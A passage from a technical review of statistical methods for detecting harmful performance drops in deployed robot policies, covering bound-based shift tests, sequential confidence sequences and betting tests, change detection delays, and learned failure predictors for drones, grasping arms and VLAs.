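The cost-based tests used the measured costs of ten completed flights, while the baselines used only the policy's scores for ten depth images. The comparison therefore shows that knowing the outcomes helps a great deal in recognising a harmless change, but it can't show that one way of analysing the evidence is better than another. The baselines can also return a score before the drone takes off, an advantage that the false alarm rates don't measure.

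The 0.1% is also less impressive than it looks, because the tests rarely raise an alarm unless the cost rises a lot. With the conference version's U of 0.222, ten flights must average a cost of about 0.61 to trigger the p-value test, although the policy's expected cost on training fields was probably only about 0.15. The test would therefore almost never raise an alarm over ten flights through slightly easier fields, but it would also usually miss a change that raised the expected cost to 0.4.

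The baselines flagged a larger share of the test sets when the rise in cost was small. This is weak evidence in their favour, because they also flagged easier fields.

Some of the baselines' false alarms may come from applying a classifier's measure of confidence to a choice of manoeuvres. An image of a cat usually has one correct label, so spreading the probability over several labels suggests that the classifier is unsure. But a drone facing a fairly open field may have three equally good ways through. If the policy gives each a probability of one third, the largest probability is low even though all three are safe. Farid and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would account for alarms in easy fields.

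Averaging over ten fields also makes a small change in the scores easy to detect. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution, and the four-obstacle fields shift them by one standard deviation. A threshold that flags 5% of ordinary fields would then flag 26% of the new ones. With scores averaged over ten fields, a threshold that flags 5% of ordinary test sets would flag 94% of the new ones. Averaging therefore helps a novelty detector do its job, which is to detect change, but it adds no information about whether the change is harmful.

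Both baselines exceeded their intended 5% false alarm rate even on new fields from the training distribution. Farid and colleagues present this as a drawback of having no guarantee. It may also be partly because they set the thresholds on the training fields, where networks tend to be more confident. With an unlimited supply of simulated fields, they could have used fresh ones instead, which would probably have fixed the false alarms on unchanged fields but not those on the four-obstacle fields.

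The baselines are also old. Their papers first appeared in 2016 and 2019, and Farid and colleagues cite versions from 2017 and 2020. The longer version of Farid and colleagues' paper still calls MaxLogit "recent" and state of the art. By 2026, *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* listed softmax confidence among the "classical" detectors. Newer monitors use a policy's internal activations or its sequence of actions, and a comparison with two classifier scores gives little evidence of how the bound-based detector would compare with them.

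A fairer test would give every method the same outcomes. Farid and colleagues cite one suitable competitor, a 2021 method by Greenberg and Mannor that detects a decline in a robot's rewards, but they did not run it. In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) set up such a comparison for a different problem, predicting whether an episode will fail. They collected 1,400 episodes of OpenVLA, a publicly released VLA, under altered conditions such as new camera views and lighting. They retrained the competing predictors on the same episodes, with the same outcome labels and split between training and test tasks.

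The OpenVLA results also support the main point of the four-obstacle experiment. OpenVLA succeeded in 751 of the 1,400 altered episodes, so a perfect novelty detector that flagged all of them would have wrongly predicted failure in more than half of them.

### Wind and narrow gaps on the real drone

For the hardware trials, Farid and colleagues used r = 300 millimetres and flew the drone ten times in each setting. The detector raised no alarm in fields with fewer obstacles or in training-like fields without wind. They take the second result as evidence that moving from the simulator to a real drone was not a harmful shift, but this evidence is weak because the average cost could have reached 0.6 without an alarm.

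They then placed a fan beside fields that followed the training distribution. The policy chooses a manoeuvre from a depth image, and the drone replays the recorded control inputs without correcting for gusts, so wind can push it towards an obstacle even when the manoeuvre would have been a good choice in still air. The average cost rose with the wind speed, and both tests raised an alarm at the fan's full strength. For the interval test to raise an alarm, the average cost must have exceeded 0.62, which is equivalent to the drone coming within about 11 centimetres of an obstacle on every flight.

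Farid and colleagues conclude that no detector based only on the policy's output could have detected the wind. They did not run the baselines in these trials, but the conclusion follows from the design because the fan does not change the depth images and therefore does not change the policy's scores. If the policy kept taking images in flight, they might show the robot drifting off course.

The result was weaker in the fields with narrower gaps, where neither test raised an alarm after ten flights. The upper bound on the p-value was 0.19, far above the 0.05 needed for an alarm. The interval test's lower bound on the rise in cost was −0.11, so conditions could still have been as good as in training.

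Either number implies an average cost of about 0.51, more than three times the simulated training cost of 0.15. At that average, the p-value test would have needed about 18 flights. The abstract's claim of detection "within just a handful of trials" is much more accurate for the bowls than for these fields.

The ten flights probably contained enough evidence for an alarm. Suppose the drone's expected cost were still 0.15 and every flight cost either 0 or 1, which makes averages vary as widely as possible. Ten flights would then average 0.5 or more only about 1% of the time. The tests raised no alarm because U and Hoeffding's inequality are both conservative.

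### Changing the cost and the permitted error rates

Farid and colleagues repeated the simulations with smaller and larger values of r. The longer version reports comparisons at two other values, 300 and 750 millimetres. At both, the cost-based tests still ignored easier fields and the baselines still flagged them. In the fields where expected cost fell by 0.6, the interval test returned "not shifted" for more than 95% of test sets.

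A fall this large is possible only if the policy's expected cost in training was at least 0.6, which happens when r is large enough for most flights to count as too close. With r = 300 and a training cost of 0.15, L is too low for ten flights ever to be judged "not shifted".

Conversely, a high training cost can make an alarm impossible. If the training cost is at least 0.6, a correct U is also at least 0.6, and the interval test needs an average cost about 0.4 above U. Since a flight's cost cannot exceed 1, ten flights could not trigger an alarm even if the drone hit an obstacle every time. An engineer who picks r therefore also determines which verdicts are possible.

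The permitted error rates have a more predictable effect. Farid and colleagues kept the error probability of the bounds at 1% and varied the rest of each permitted rate. When they raised both permitted rates from 5% to 40%, many "unknown" verdicts became "shifted" or "not shifted". After ten flights, the average cost has to exceed U by 0.40 for an alarm at the 5% setting, but only by 0.22 at the 40% setting. Lowering the threshold to 0.22 at the 5% setting would take about 34 flights.

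They also tried a setting for safety-critical work, which permits false alarms up to 90% of the time but wrong "not shifted" verdicts at most 10% of the time. In this setting, an average 0.08 above U is enough to trigger an alarm. The error rates in simulation stayed below these limits, as guaranteed, but a 90% limit offers little protection against false alarms.

On the narrow-gap fields, the average cost was about 0.29 above U, so the interval test would have raised an alarm after the same ten flights if the permitted false alarm rate had been set to a moderate level, slightly above 20%.

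## How can falling performance be caught while the robot keeps working?

A delivery drone has no planned last flight, so its operator wants to check the results after every flight and ground the drone as soon as they look bad enough. The fixed-batch tests of Farid and colleagues don't allow this, because every extra check is another chance of a false alarm.

Suppose a policy failed in 10% of its training episodes and still fails in 10% after deployment, so any alarm would be false. An exact binomial test at the 5% level, applied once after 20 episodes, raises an alarm if the robot has failed at least five times, which happens 4.3% of the time. If the operator instead applies the test after every episode, it raises an alarm if the robot fails twice in the first three episodes, three times in the first eight, four times in the first fourteen, or five times in the first twenty. The probability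 of a false alarm within 20 episodes is then 9.1%, and it keeps growing for as long as the robot works.

Podkopaev and Ramdas show the same effect in a simulation. They generated random outcomes with a mean of 0.6 and computed a standard lower confidence bound, which should lie above the mean at most 10% of the time. The error rate stayed within that limit when they checked the bound once, at any sample size up to 1,000, but soon exceeded it when they checked repeatedly as the data came in.

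The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error among the checks. With 100 checks and a total of 5%, each check gets 0.05%. This keeps the total error within the limit but is stricter than necessary, because consecutive checks share most of their data and so tend to raise false alarms together. Two better options are to simulate the repeated checks to find out how often they raise false alarms, or to use a bound that holds at every check at once.

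### Weighting the rewards within an episode

Greenberg and Mannor (2021) introduced the simulation approach in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*. Their test uses the reward, a score that the robot receives at every step and is trained to maximise. A fall in expected reward corresponds to a rise in expected cost.

The method first records the finished policy's rewards over many ordinary episodes of T steps each. It assumes that episodes are independent but allows steps within an episode to depend on each other. In HalfCheetah, a simulation in which a two-dimensional cheetah learns to run, a reward is correlated with rewards hundreds of steps later, and rewards are much noisier in some parts of the episode than in others.

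These recordings give an estimate of the covariance matrix Σ. Its diagonal contains the variance of the reward at each step, and its other entries measure how the rewards at two steps vary together. The test then computes a weighted sum of the new rewards,

s = w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + … + w_T X_T, with weights w = Σ⁻¹**1**,

where X_t is the reward at step t and **1** is a column of ones. It raises an alarm when s falls below a threshold.

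A two-step episode shows why the weights help. Suppose the two rewards are independent, with variances 1 and 9, and a change lowers both expected rewards by ε. The plain sum falls by 2ε on average and has a standard deviation of √(1 + 9) ≈ 3.16, so it falls by 0.63ε standard deviations. The inverse covariance matrix gives the steps weights of 1 and 1/9. The weighted sum falls by 1.11ε on average, but its standard deviation is 1.05, so it falls by 1.05ε standard deviations. The weighted test is therefore about 1.67 times as sensitive.

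With ε = 1, normally distributed rewards and a single test at the 5% level after ten episodes, the plain sum catches the change 64% of the time and the weighted sum 95% of the time. The plain sum would need about 2.8 times as many episodes to do as well. For any covariance matrix, this factor is

G² = (**1**ᵀΣ⁻¹**1**)(**1**ᵀΣ**1**) / T²,

which is never below 1 and grows as the steps become more unequal.

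Greenberg and Mannor prove that if the rewards are normally distributed and the change lowers the reward at every step by the same amount, no test with the same false alarm rate catches the change more often than their weighted sum of the rewards. If the rewards are not normally distributed, the weighted sum is still at least as sensitive as the plain average when there are many episodes.

The assumption of an equal drop at every step matters more. If the two rewards in the example had a correlation of 0.8, the second weight would be negative, because the noisy second reward would mainly cancel noise in the first. A drop confined to the second step would then raise the score and look like an improvement. For uneven changes, Greenberg and Mannor offer a "partial" test, which adds up only the lowest values after weighting (the lowest 90% in their experiments).

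### Setting the threshold by simulation

To monitor a working robot, Greenberg and Mannor repeat the test at regular points within each episode. Each time, they run it on two windows of recent episodes, one short and one long. The short window reveals a large drop quickly, and the long one contains enough data to confirm a small drop.

They set the alarm threshold with a bootstrap, a method that creates artificial data by resampling real data:

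1. Draw whole episodes at random from the recordings, with replacement, and join them into an artificial deployment in which nothing has changed.
2. Run every test that the monitor would run during this deployment and keep the smallest p-value.
3. Repeat this many times, and set the threshold so that only 5% of the artificial deployments have a smallest p-value below it.

Drawing whole episodes preserves the correlations between steps, and running every test accounts for the overlap between checks. The computation takes about half an hour on one processor core for each simulated environment and test statistic, and it has to run only once, before deployment.

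The resulting limit applies to a deployment of fixed length, which was 30 or 50 episodes in the experiments. A monitor with a 5% false alarm rate per 50 episodes would raise roughly one false alarm per 1,000 episodes. The limit is approximate because it depends on how well the recordings represent ordinary operation. For HalfCheetah, 300 recorded episodes were enough to set the false alarm rate reliably. Recording that many is quick in simulation but could take days on a real arm.

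### Results on three simulated bodies

Greenberg and Mannor tested the method on HalfCheetah, Pendulum (keeping a pole upright) and Humanoid (walking without falling), running each altered condition 100 times. The false alarm rate stayed close to 5% in all three environments, even though the monitor made 2,000 checks in HalfCheetah (40 per episode for 50 episodes).

In all three, they raised the control cost, a penalty in the reward for using force. In Pendulum, they also added random noise to the actions. The weighted tests detected these changes in every run, usually within a few episodes. The plain average and two standard tests, CUSUM and Hotelling's, detected them in few runs. In Pendulum, the plain average missed even a tripled control cost. Smaller changes took longer to detect. In HalfCheetah, a 30% increase in control cost was detected with the five-episode window, but a 10% increase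 was detected only with the 50-episode window.

The control-cost results are weaker evidence about robots. A fixed policy doesn't use the reward to choose its actions, so changing the control cost changes the score but not how the simulated body moves. A penalty on force also affects many steps in a similar way, which suits the weighted test. Changes to gravity, mass or limb length are closer to what a real robot might encounter, and the results for those were more mixed.

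In Pendulum, the variance of the reward differs by up to five orders of magnitude between steps, so a few steps dominate the weighted sum. When Greenberg and Mannor shortened the pole, the weighted tests raised alarms even though the average reward had risen. They regard this as an advantage because the tests can reveal a small change before it becomes damaging. But if harm means a lower expected reward, these were false alarms. When they lengthened the pole, the average reward fell while the heavily weighted rewards rose slightly, and the weighted tests did badly.

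A mixed test, which runs the partial test alongside standard ones, performed reasonably in every condition. It seems to be the sensible default, although a heavily weighted step can still trigger it even if the average reward has not fallen.

In some HalfCheetah conditions, the standard tests did better with the first 100 steps of an episode than with ten full episodes, because the later steps are so noisy that they obscure the earlier evidence.

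When a robot gets informative rewards at every step, the method can raise an alarm during the first bad episode, which is a large advantage over tests that need completed episodes. It helps little when a robot arm receives only a 0 or 1 at the end of each episode, because there are no step-by-step rewards to weight. It also has no tolerance for small drops in performance, and Greenberg and Mannor leave adding one to future work.

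Reward may be a slow signal even when it is available at every step. In *The Informational Cost of Agency* (2026), an alarm based on reward took a median of 184 observation windows to react to a disturbance, compared with 42 for a measure of the interaction between an agent and its environment. The reward alarm used a simple threshold of three standard deviations, so a weighted test might have closed part of the gap. The faster measure also reacts to changes in the interaction that do not lower the reward.

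### A bound that holds at every check

Podkopaev and Ramdas build their test on a confidence sequence. An ordinary 95% confidence bound is correct with 95% probability at one sample size chosen in advance. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of bounds, one after each observation, and the probability that all of them are correct is at least 95%. The operator can therefore check as often as they like and stop at any time.

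The test has three parts. Before deployment, the engineer runs the policy in fresh environments from the training distribution and computes an upper bound U on its expected cost, which is wrong with probability at most δ_S. After each deployment episode t, the confidence sequence provides a lower bound L_t on the expected cost in the new conditions. The probability that L_t is ever too high is at most δ_T. The test raises an alarm as soon as

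L_t > U + ε,

where ε is the tolerated rise in cost. As in the interval test, the two error probabilities add up, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ_S + δ_T, however long the robot works. A PAC-Bayes bound on the policy's cost could serve as U too.

Outcomes can also arrive late or in batches. A warehouse could score the day's picks overnight and update the bound in the morning, but a robot whose performance had dropped would keep failing until then.

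### What the freedom to check costs

We can build a crude confidence sequence from Hoeffding's inequality by giving episode t an error allowance of δ/(t(t + 1)). These allowances add up to δ, because 1/(t(t + 1)) = 1/t − 1/(t + 1) and all the intermediate terms cancel. The lower bound after t episodes is then

L_t = average cost − √(ln(t(t + 1)/δ) / 2t).

If the training bound is 0.15 and the tolerance is 0.05, the lower bound must exceed 0.20. With δ = 0.025 and a robot that fails in half of its episodes, the square root must be below 0.30, which first happens at t = 68. A single test planned in advance uses ln(1/δ) in place of ln(t(t + 1)/δ) and needs only 21 episodes. Checking after every episode therefore takes 47 more episodes, with over 20 more failures.

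The comparison favors the planned test, because the engineer would have to know the new failure rate to choose 21 as the sample size. If every attempt in the new conditions failed, the crude sequence would raise an alarm after six episodes, while the robot with a planned test would still run all 21.

Much of the gap comes from the crude way of dividing the error. Podkopaev and Ramdas get better results with sequences that adapt to the variance of the costs, and their most sensitive test with independent, identically distributed data used a method based on betting. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) explains the idea as a gambler who bets against the null hypothesis. Here the null hypothesis is that the failure rate is at most 0.20. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1, and after each episode the wealth is multiplied by

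1 + λ(cost − 0.20),

where λ is the stake, chosen before the episode. If the null hypothesis is true, the expected wealth can't grow. By a result called Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ. A wealth of 40 is therefore enough for an alarm at δ = 0.025.

With a constant stake of 1, each failure multiplies the wealth by 1.8 and each success by 0.8. The table compares this bet with the two other methods.

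| Observed failure rate | Single planned test | Crude sequence | Bet with a stake of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 episodes | 6 | 7 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 13 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 21 | 68 | 21 |
| 0.3 | 185 | 861 | 184 |

At failure rates of 0.5 and 0.3, the bet needs no more episodes than the planned test and still allows a check after every episode. This is because the planned test relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which is loose. But if the stake is constant and the failure rate is 0.25, the wealth shrinks over time and an alarm becomes very unlikely, even though that rate is above the limit. Practical betting methods therefore adjust the stake based on the episodes so far.

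Podkopaev and Ramdas tested their monitor on image classifiers, not robots. They altered handwritten digits in several ways, and with a tolerance of ten percentage points, the only change that consistently triggered an alarm was moving the digits within the image, arguably the mildest change to the human eye. They also examined a sequential test for any departure from identically distributed data. It behaved much the same under slow harmless drift as under slow harmful drift, even though its scores depended on the true labels.

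### When a good record hides a recent decline

Conditions around a robot often change gradually, as floors wear and seasons pass. Podkopaev and Ramdas allow for this by testing the running risk, which is the average of the expected costs of all episodes so far. They use a confidence sequence called the conjugate-mixture empirical-Bernstein bound, which requires independent episodes but lets the expected cost vary. The betting bound isn't valid here because it assumes that the expected cost stays the same. In a simulation where conditions got worse in steps, their test consistently detected the harmful rise in running risk.

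The running average reacts slowly after a long period of good performance. Suppose a robot completes 1,000 episodes with a failure rate of 10%, and the rate then jumps to 50%. The average doesn't pass 20% until 334 episodes later, after about 167 more failures. Until then, the null hypothesis is true and the test correctly raises no alarm, although anyone watching the robot would have stopped it long before.

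One solution is to start a new test at every episode and raise an alarm when any test does. The test that starts when the change happens excludes the earlier good episodes, so they can't dilute the evidence of a drop. However, with so many tests running, a false alarm will probably happen eventually, so the guarantee is weaker and only limits how often false alarms happen. Podkopaev and Ramdas cite a 1971 result by Lorden, which implies that if each test has at most a δ chance of ever raising a false alarm, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ episodes.

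With δ = 0.001, that is at least 1,000 episodes. A bet with a stake of 1 now has to reach a wealth of 1,000. At a failure rate of 50%, it gets there about 38 episodes after the change, so the robot fails about 19 times before the alarm. Most operators would accept an occasional false alarm to avoid the other 150 or so failures.

### How the delay depends on the size of the harm

*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) uses two confidence sequences to detect a recent change. The forward sequence starts with the first episode. The backward sequence starts with the latest episode and adds earlier ones in reverse order. If nothing has changed, both should contain the same expected cost, so the detector raises an alarm when they no longer overlap. To detect only harmful changes, it raises an alarm only when the backward sequence's lower bound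 is higher than the forward sequence's upper bound.

If each sequence has an error probability of α, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/(2α) − 3/2 episodes, or about 500 for α = 0.001. The detection delay is the number of episodes between the change and the alarm. When the cost before the change is known, Shekhar and Ramdas prove that the average delay grows no faster than

σ² × (ln(1/Δ) + ln(1/α)) / Δ²,

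where Δ is the rise in expected cost and σ² is the variance of the cost after the change. The bound does not depend on how long the robot worked well beforehand. A simpler detector that uses only the forward sequence lacks this property, and its delay grows roughly with the square root of the time before the change.

As with the fixed-batch tests, small declines in performance take much longer to detect than large ones, so they can do more damage before the alarm. If delays follow the formula, a rise in the failure rate from 10% to 20% takes at least ten times as long to detect as a rise from 10% to 50%. The robot fails less often at the 20% rate, but it runs for so much longer before the alarm that it has over four times as many failures.

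Simulations by Shekhar and Ramdas confirmed the inverse-square pattern, including for a simple classifier whose error rate rose. The delays can be long. In one run, the average of a noisy signal rose by 0.4 standard deviations after 800 observations, and the alarm came 464 observations later. A robot that produces one outcome per episode could take weeks to collect that many.

### Few uses on working robots

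Robotics researchers have used these statistics mostly to evaluate policies before deployment. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses a sequential test to compare robot policies, and *AnyRank* (2026) extends the approach to ranking several of them. Both methods are designed to stop the trials as soon as the answer is clear. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* supplements scarce real trials with simulated ones to narrow the bounds on a robot's performance. A deployment monitor could use such a bound as U. *Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust* (2026) instead uses confidence sequences to decide which other robots in a team to trust.

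Applications to the expected cost of a deployed robot policy are hard to find. Zhang and colleagues, who extend Podkopaev and Ramdas's test to cases with few outcome labels, mention robotics as an example, but their experiments cover image classification, language models and telecommunications. The main obstacle is probably collecting enough outcomes. Podkopaev and Ramdas used 1,000 labelled examples just to estimate the training cost in their simulations, and a robot has to run a whole episode to produce each one.

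A monitor gets many more observations if it works step by step. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the betting method at each step. A barrier certificate assigns every state of the robot a number that is never negative and is at least 1 in unsafe states. If the expected number never rises from one step to the next, an episode that starts at 0.05 has at most a 5% chance of ever becoming unsafe. A certificate learned from data may not meet this condition in new surroundings. The monitor therefore bets that the number will rise and raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 1/α.

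Cao and colleagues tested the monitor on a VLA, with a prepared intervention that starts when the alarm is raised. Together they reduced the number of unsafe episodes and added 0.43 milliseconds of computation per step. The intervention can start during an episode, which is earlier than any test on completed episodes would allow. However, an alarm means that the certificate no longer fits the robot's behaviour, which does not necessarily mean that expected cost has risen. Cao and colleagues also note that a robot can move towards danger without raising an alarm if its movements stay consistent with the certificate.

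The wealth resets to 1 at the start of every episode, so the false alarm limit applies to each episode separately. With a 5% limit, up to five false alarms are expected in 100 harmless episodes. Cao and colleagues note that an engineer can cap the total by halving the limit with each episode, to α/2, α/4, α/8 and so on. But for α = 5%, an alarm in the tenth episode would then require a wealth of 20,480 instead of 20, making the monitor much less sensitive.

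They also considered lowering the threshold early in an episode, when a warning leaves the most time to act, but proved that this can push the false alarm rate above α. Raising the early threshold avoids this problem but delays those warnings.

*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) also uses the outcomes of a deployed VLA. After each episode, it uses the outcome to update a score that predicts failure, rather than to test whether expected cost has risen.

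## What can a monitor trained on past failures predict?

Most of the tests described so far use the costs of finished episodes to judge whether conditions have worsened. A failure predictor instead estimates whether an episode will fail while it is still running. It learns from recorded episodes labeled with their outcomes. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (Farid, Snyder and colleagues, 2022) trains such a predictor for a finished policy and gives it a PAC-Bayes guarantee.

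### One episode, one data point

At every step, the predictor reads the latest camera images and outputs 1 (an alarm) if it expects a failure and 0 if it doesn't. PAC-Bayes theory requires independent data, but consecutive images from one flight are nearly identical. Farid and colleagues therefore grade the predictor only once per episode. The predictor is wrong if the robot fails without an earlier alarm, or if it raises any alarm during an episode that would have succeeded. Each episode takes place in a newly drawn environment, so the grades are independent.

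The bound has the same form as the earlier bounds on a policy's cost, with the predictor's error in place of the cost. The prior P₀ and the posterior P are now distributions over predictors. With m training environments and probability at least 1 − δ,

expected error ≤ training error + B, where B = √([KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√m / δ)] / 2m).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P‖P₀), also measures how far training has moved the posterior from the prior. The bound limits the average error of predictors drawn from the posterior, so Farid and colleagues draw a predictor for each new environment in their simulated tests. With 10,000 environments and δ = 0.01, B is at least 2.2 percentage points.

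### A low error rate that misses every failure

A predictor can have a low error rate and still be useless. Farid and colleagues show this with a one-step example. The robot observes a number o, and an unseen disturbance adds ε. Both numbers are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The robot fails if their sum is at least 1, which happens in 12.5% of episodes, so a predictor that never predicts failure is wrong only 12.5% of the time.

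The predictor's only input is o. When o is positive, the chance of failure is o/2, which is at most 50%, at o = 1. Success is always at least as likely as failure, so the predictor that makes the fewest errors never raises an alarm. Its error rate is 12.5%, and it misses every failure. More training data would not help, because no predictor that uses only o can make fewer errors.

If the predictor raised an alarm whenever o exceeded 0.5, it would catch 75% of the failures and flag about 18% of the successes. Its error rate would rise to 18.75%, but anyone who considers a crash worse than an unnecessary stop would prefer this threshold.

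Farid and colleagues therefore also train predictors to minimise

(1 − λ) × miss rate + λ × false alarm rate,

where the engineer picks λ between 0 and 1. Both rates are shares of episodes here: the miss rate is a share of the failed episodes only, so rare failures count as much as common ones. This makes a bound harder to prove, because the number of failed episodes varies by chance from one training set to the next. The proof replaces the observed share of failures with p, a lower limit on their true share that holds with high probability. If failures are rarer than successes, setting λ = 0 gives a bound on the miss rate alone:

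miss rate ≤ training miss rate + (5/3)√((1 − p) ln(2/δ) / mp) + B/p.

When failures are rare, the last term makes the bound useless without a very large number of training environments. For a policy that fails 1% of the time, 10,000 environments give a B/p of at least 2.2, too large to limit a rate that cannot exceed 1. Lowering this term to 0.1 would take more than six million environments. A fixed number of failures is enough for the middle term, which depends on that number, mp, but not for the last term. Farid and colleagues remark that a fixed number is enough however rare failures are, though they acknowledge that a policy with a 99.9% success rate might need a very large training set.

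### Bounds and observed errors

Farid and colleagues tested the predictor on a drone and a grasping arm. The drone chooses among recorded manoeuvres, as in the earlier experiments, and stops and lands if the predictor raises an alarm. The drone needs about half a second to stop, and the predictor receives 20 depth images a second, so a useful warning must come at least ten images before the crash. The drone flies in two settings, one with obstacles at random positions and one with some obstacles hidden behind others, where its curved paths may run into them.

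The arm approaches one of three mugs in five steps, guided by a camera on its wrist. It fails if it doesn't lift the mug or if it hits the mug too hard. Farid and colleagues used three versions of the grasping policy, saved at different points in training.

| Setting | Policy's failure rate | Bound on predictor's error | Error in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, random obstacles | 25.3% | 12.8% | 10.1% |
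| Drone, hidden obstacles | 51.4% | 15.4% | 12.5% |
| Grasping, best policy | about 12% | 8.7% | 5.8% |
| Grasping, middle policy | about 22% | 13.0% | 10.1% |
| Grasping, weakest policy | nearly half | 14.2% | 11.8% |

The bounds are within three percentage points of the observed errors. A predictor that never raised an alarm would be wrong as often as the policy fails, so the trained predictor improves on it most for policies that fail often. For the best grasping policy, the trained predictor only halves the error.

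On the real drone, 11 of 30 flights would have ended in a crash, and the predictor stopped all 11. It also stopped three of the 19 safe flights. Farid and colleagues repeated each stopped flight without the predictor to find out how it would have ended. With only 11 failures, the true miss rate could be as high as 24% at 95% confidence. In 30 real grasps with the best policy, the predictor made two errors, both false alarms. With the middle policy, it made four errors, including one miss. Four in 30 is 13.3%, slightly above the bound of 13.0%, but a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

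Some warnings come very late. In one grasping trial, the predictor raised its alarm at the last of five steps, just before a gripper finger hit the rim of the mug. An arm that can stop between steps could still avoid the collision, but it would have no time to try a different approach.

### Where the guarantee ends

The guarantee covers only new environments from the training distribution, such as mugs and obstacle fields that the predictor hasn't seen. If that distribution changes, the predictor may still work, but the bound on its error no longer holds, and this is when an operator would most like to rely on the bound. Farid and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

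A partial exception is a shift that makes failures more common without changing what failing and successful episodes look like. The miss rate and the false alarm rate then stay the same, so the separate bounds on them still hold. Denser fields of familiar obstacles might come close to this. A fan that pushes the drone off course would not, because the failing flights would look different from those in training.

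### Reading the activations of a large policy

Recent failure predictors for VLAs don't have a comparable bound on their misses, so the evidence for them is experimental. Many use the policy's activations, the numbers its network computes while turning an image into an action. In the influential detector from *SAFE* (2025), a small network turns the activations from the policy's last layer into a failure score at each step. Its training labels record only whether each episode succeeded, not when it went wrong.

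The usual measure for these monitors is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC is easy to inflate in simulators that end an episode as soon as the robot succeeds, because failures then always last longer and a monitor could identify them by elapsed time alone. For its LIBERO results, *SAFE* avoids this by cutting all episodes of a task to the same length.

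The experiments hold out whole tasks. On LIBERO-10, a set of ten long simulated tabletop tasks, the detector trains on seven and is tested on the other three. The real arm had 13 tasks, three of them held out, with 30 successes and 30 failures per task. Averaged over the simulated benchmarks, one version of the detector scored 0.81 on new episodes of its training tasks and 0.78 on unseen tasks. On the real arm, its score fell from 0.87 to 0.64. The paper attributes this drop to the greater variety of the real tasks, whose failures had less in common.

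The alarm threshold also transferred poorly to unseen tasks, where the false alarm rate exceeded the chosen level in three of five benchmarks. The threshold came from conformal prediction on successful episodes of the training tasks.

With the policy π0-FAST on LIBERO, the detector flagged 40% of the failures after the first step. The robot has hardly moved by then, so these warnings must come from the task, the starting scene or the policy's initial plan. They are closer to predictions that a case will be difficult than to detections of an error. Other episodes looked fine to a human observer until time ran out, and the detector struggled with those too.

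*SAFE* tests new tasks but not new kinds of disturbance, such as a changed camera position or different lighting. It therefore doesn't cover a robot that keeps doing its usual job in altered surroundings.

### Warnings in the steps before a failure

In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren covered part of OpenVLA's camera image with a black rectangle, which lowered the policy's success rate on five LIBERO-10 tasks from 57% to 17%, with 100 episodes in each condition. They then fitted a logistic regression to the activations of one layer. They labeled a step positive if a failure, such as a dropped object or stalled progress, followed within 20 steps.

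Within the failed episodes, the regression separated the last 15 steps before a failure from the other steps with an AUROC of 0.972. An alternative signal, the variation in the policy's action under slight image changes, scored 0.496, no better than guessing. But the fitting and test episodes shared the same tasks, starting states and random seed, so the regression's score may depend on the situations being familiar. The score may also partly reflect how far the task had progressed, since steps just before a failure tend to come late. Despite the high AUROC, only about 35% of the flagged steps, averaged over the possible thresholds, were in the 15-step window, because such steps are rare.

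Mahato and Ren also tested the regression on two kinds of shift it had not been trained on. When they moved the image to imitate camera jitter, the regression's AUROC was 0.689, well below its score under occlusion but better than guessing. When they changed the colours, they could not compute an AUROC because none of the 100 episodes failed. This is surprising, since the same policy failed in 43 of 100 unaltered episodes.

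The monitor would be hard to use as an alarm because it warns so often. Mahato and Ren set the threshold so that 5% of the steps in unaltered episodes scored above it, and the monitor issued an average of 3.32 separate warnings per episode. Even a low rate per step adds up over a whole episode. Some of the warnings may have been correct, because the policy also fails without occlusion, but a robot that stopped for each one would rarely finish a task without interruption.

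### Combining the kind of shift with the robot's behaviour

Zhu and colleagues build their predictor, VLA-Scope, for episodes in which something has already changed. It first uses the starting image and the instruction to decide whether the input is unusual and which of seven kinds of shift it shows: background, camera, language, light, noise, layout or the robot's starting state. A logistic regression then combines these results with 14 measurements of the robot's actions so far and a compressed average of the policy's activations. They train the regression on final outcomes and test it on each of ten tasks in turn, leaving that task out of training.

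The kind of shift alone helps predict failure. OpenVLA failed in 27.5% of the episodes with a changed layout and 77.5% of those with a changed camera, and a predictor given only the kind of shift reached an AUROC of 0.67. The full predictor scored 0.69 after ten actions, 0.77 after 30 and 0.85 after 60, in episodes of up to 220 actions. The SAFE detector, retrained on the same episodes, scored 0.81 after 60 actions.

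The predictor's usefulness depends on how the robot uses its alarms. If the robot consults the predictor only once, after 60 actions, the predictor flags 71% of the episodes that will fail and 13% of those that will succeed. If the robot stops at the first alarm, by that point it will have stopped 84% of the episodes that would have failed, but also 51% of those that would have succeeded, because the score often rises briefly during successful episodes. To avoid stopping half of the successful episodes, an operator would have to raise the threshold, wait longer or require the alarm to persist.

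Two of the predictor's errors show why early prediction is hard. In one episode, the robot paused while grasping an object, which raised the score just above the threshold, but it then secured the object and succeeded. In another, nothing looked wrong after 60 actions, but the robot almost stopped moving at about action 68 and never completed the task. The predictor may have missed this failure because there was nothing to detect yet.

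The first stage also creates blind spots, because in normal operation the predictor gives a risk score only if the starting input looks unusual. It would have left 216 of the 1,400 altered episodes unscored, including 45 that failed. A shift that appears later or doesn't affect the starting image, like the delayed actions in *LIBERO-MOR*, would probably get no score either. All seven kinds of shift were present in training, so the results don't show how well the predictor handles a new kind. The classifier would have to assign it to one of the seven, and the risk score would then start from the wrong failure rate.

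### Shifts that were missing from training

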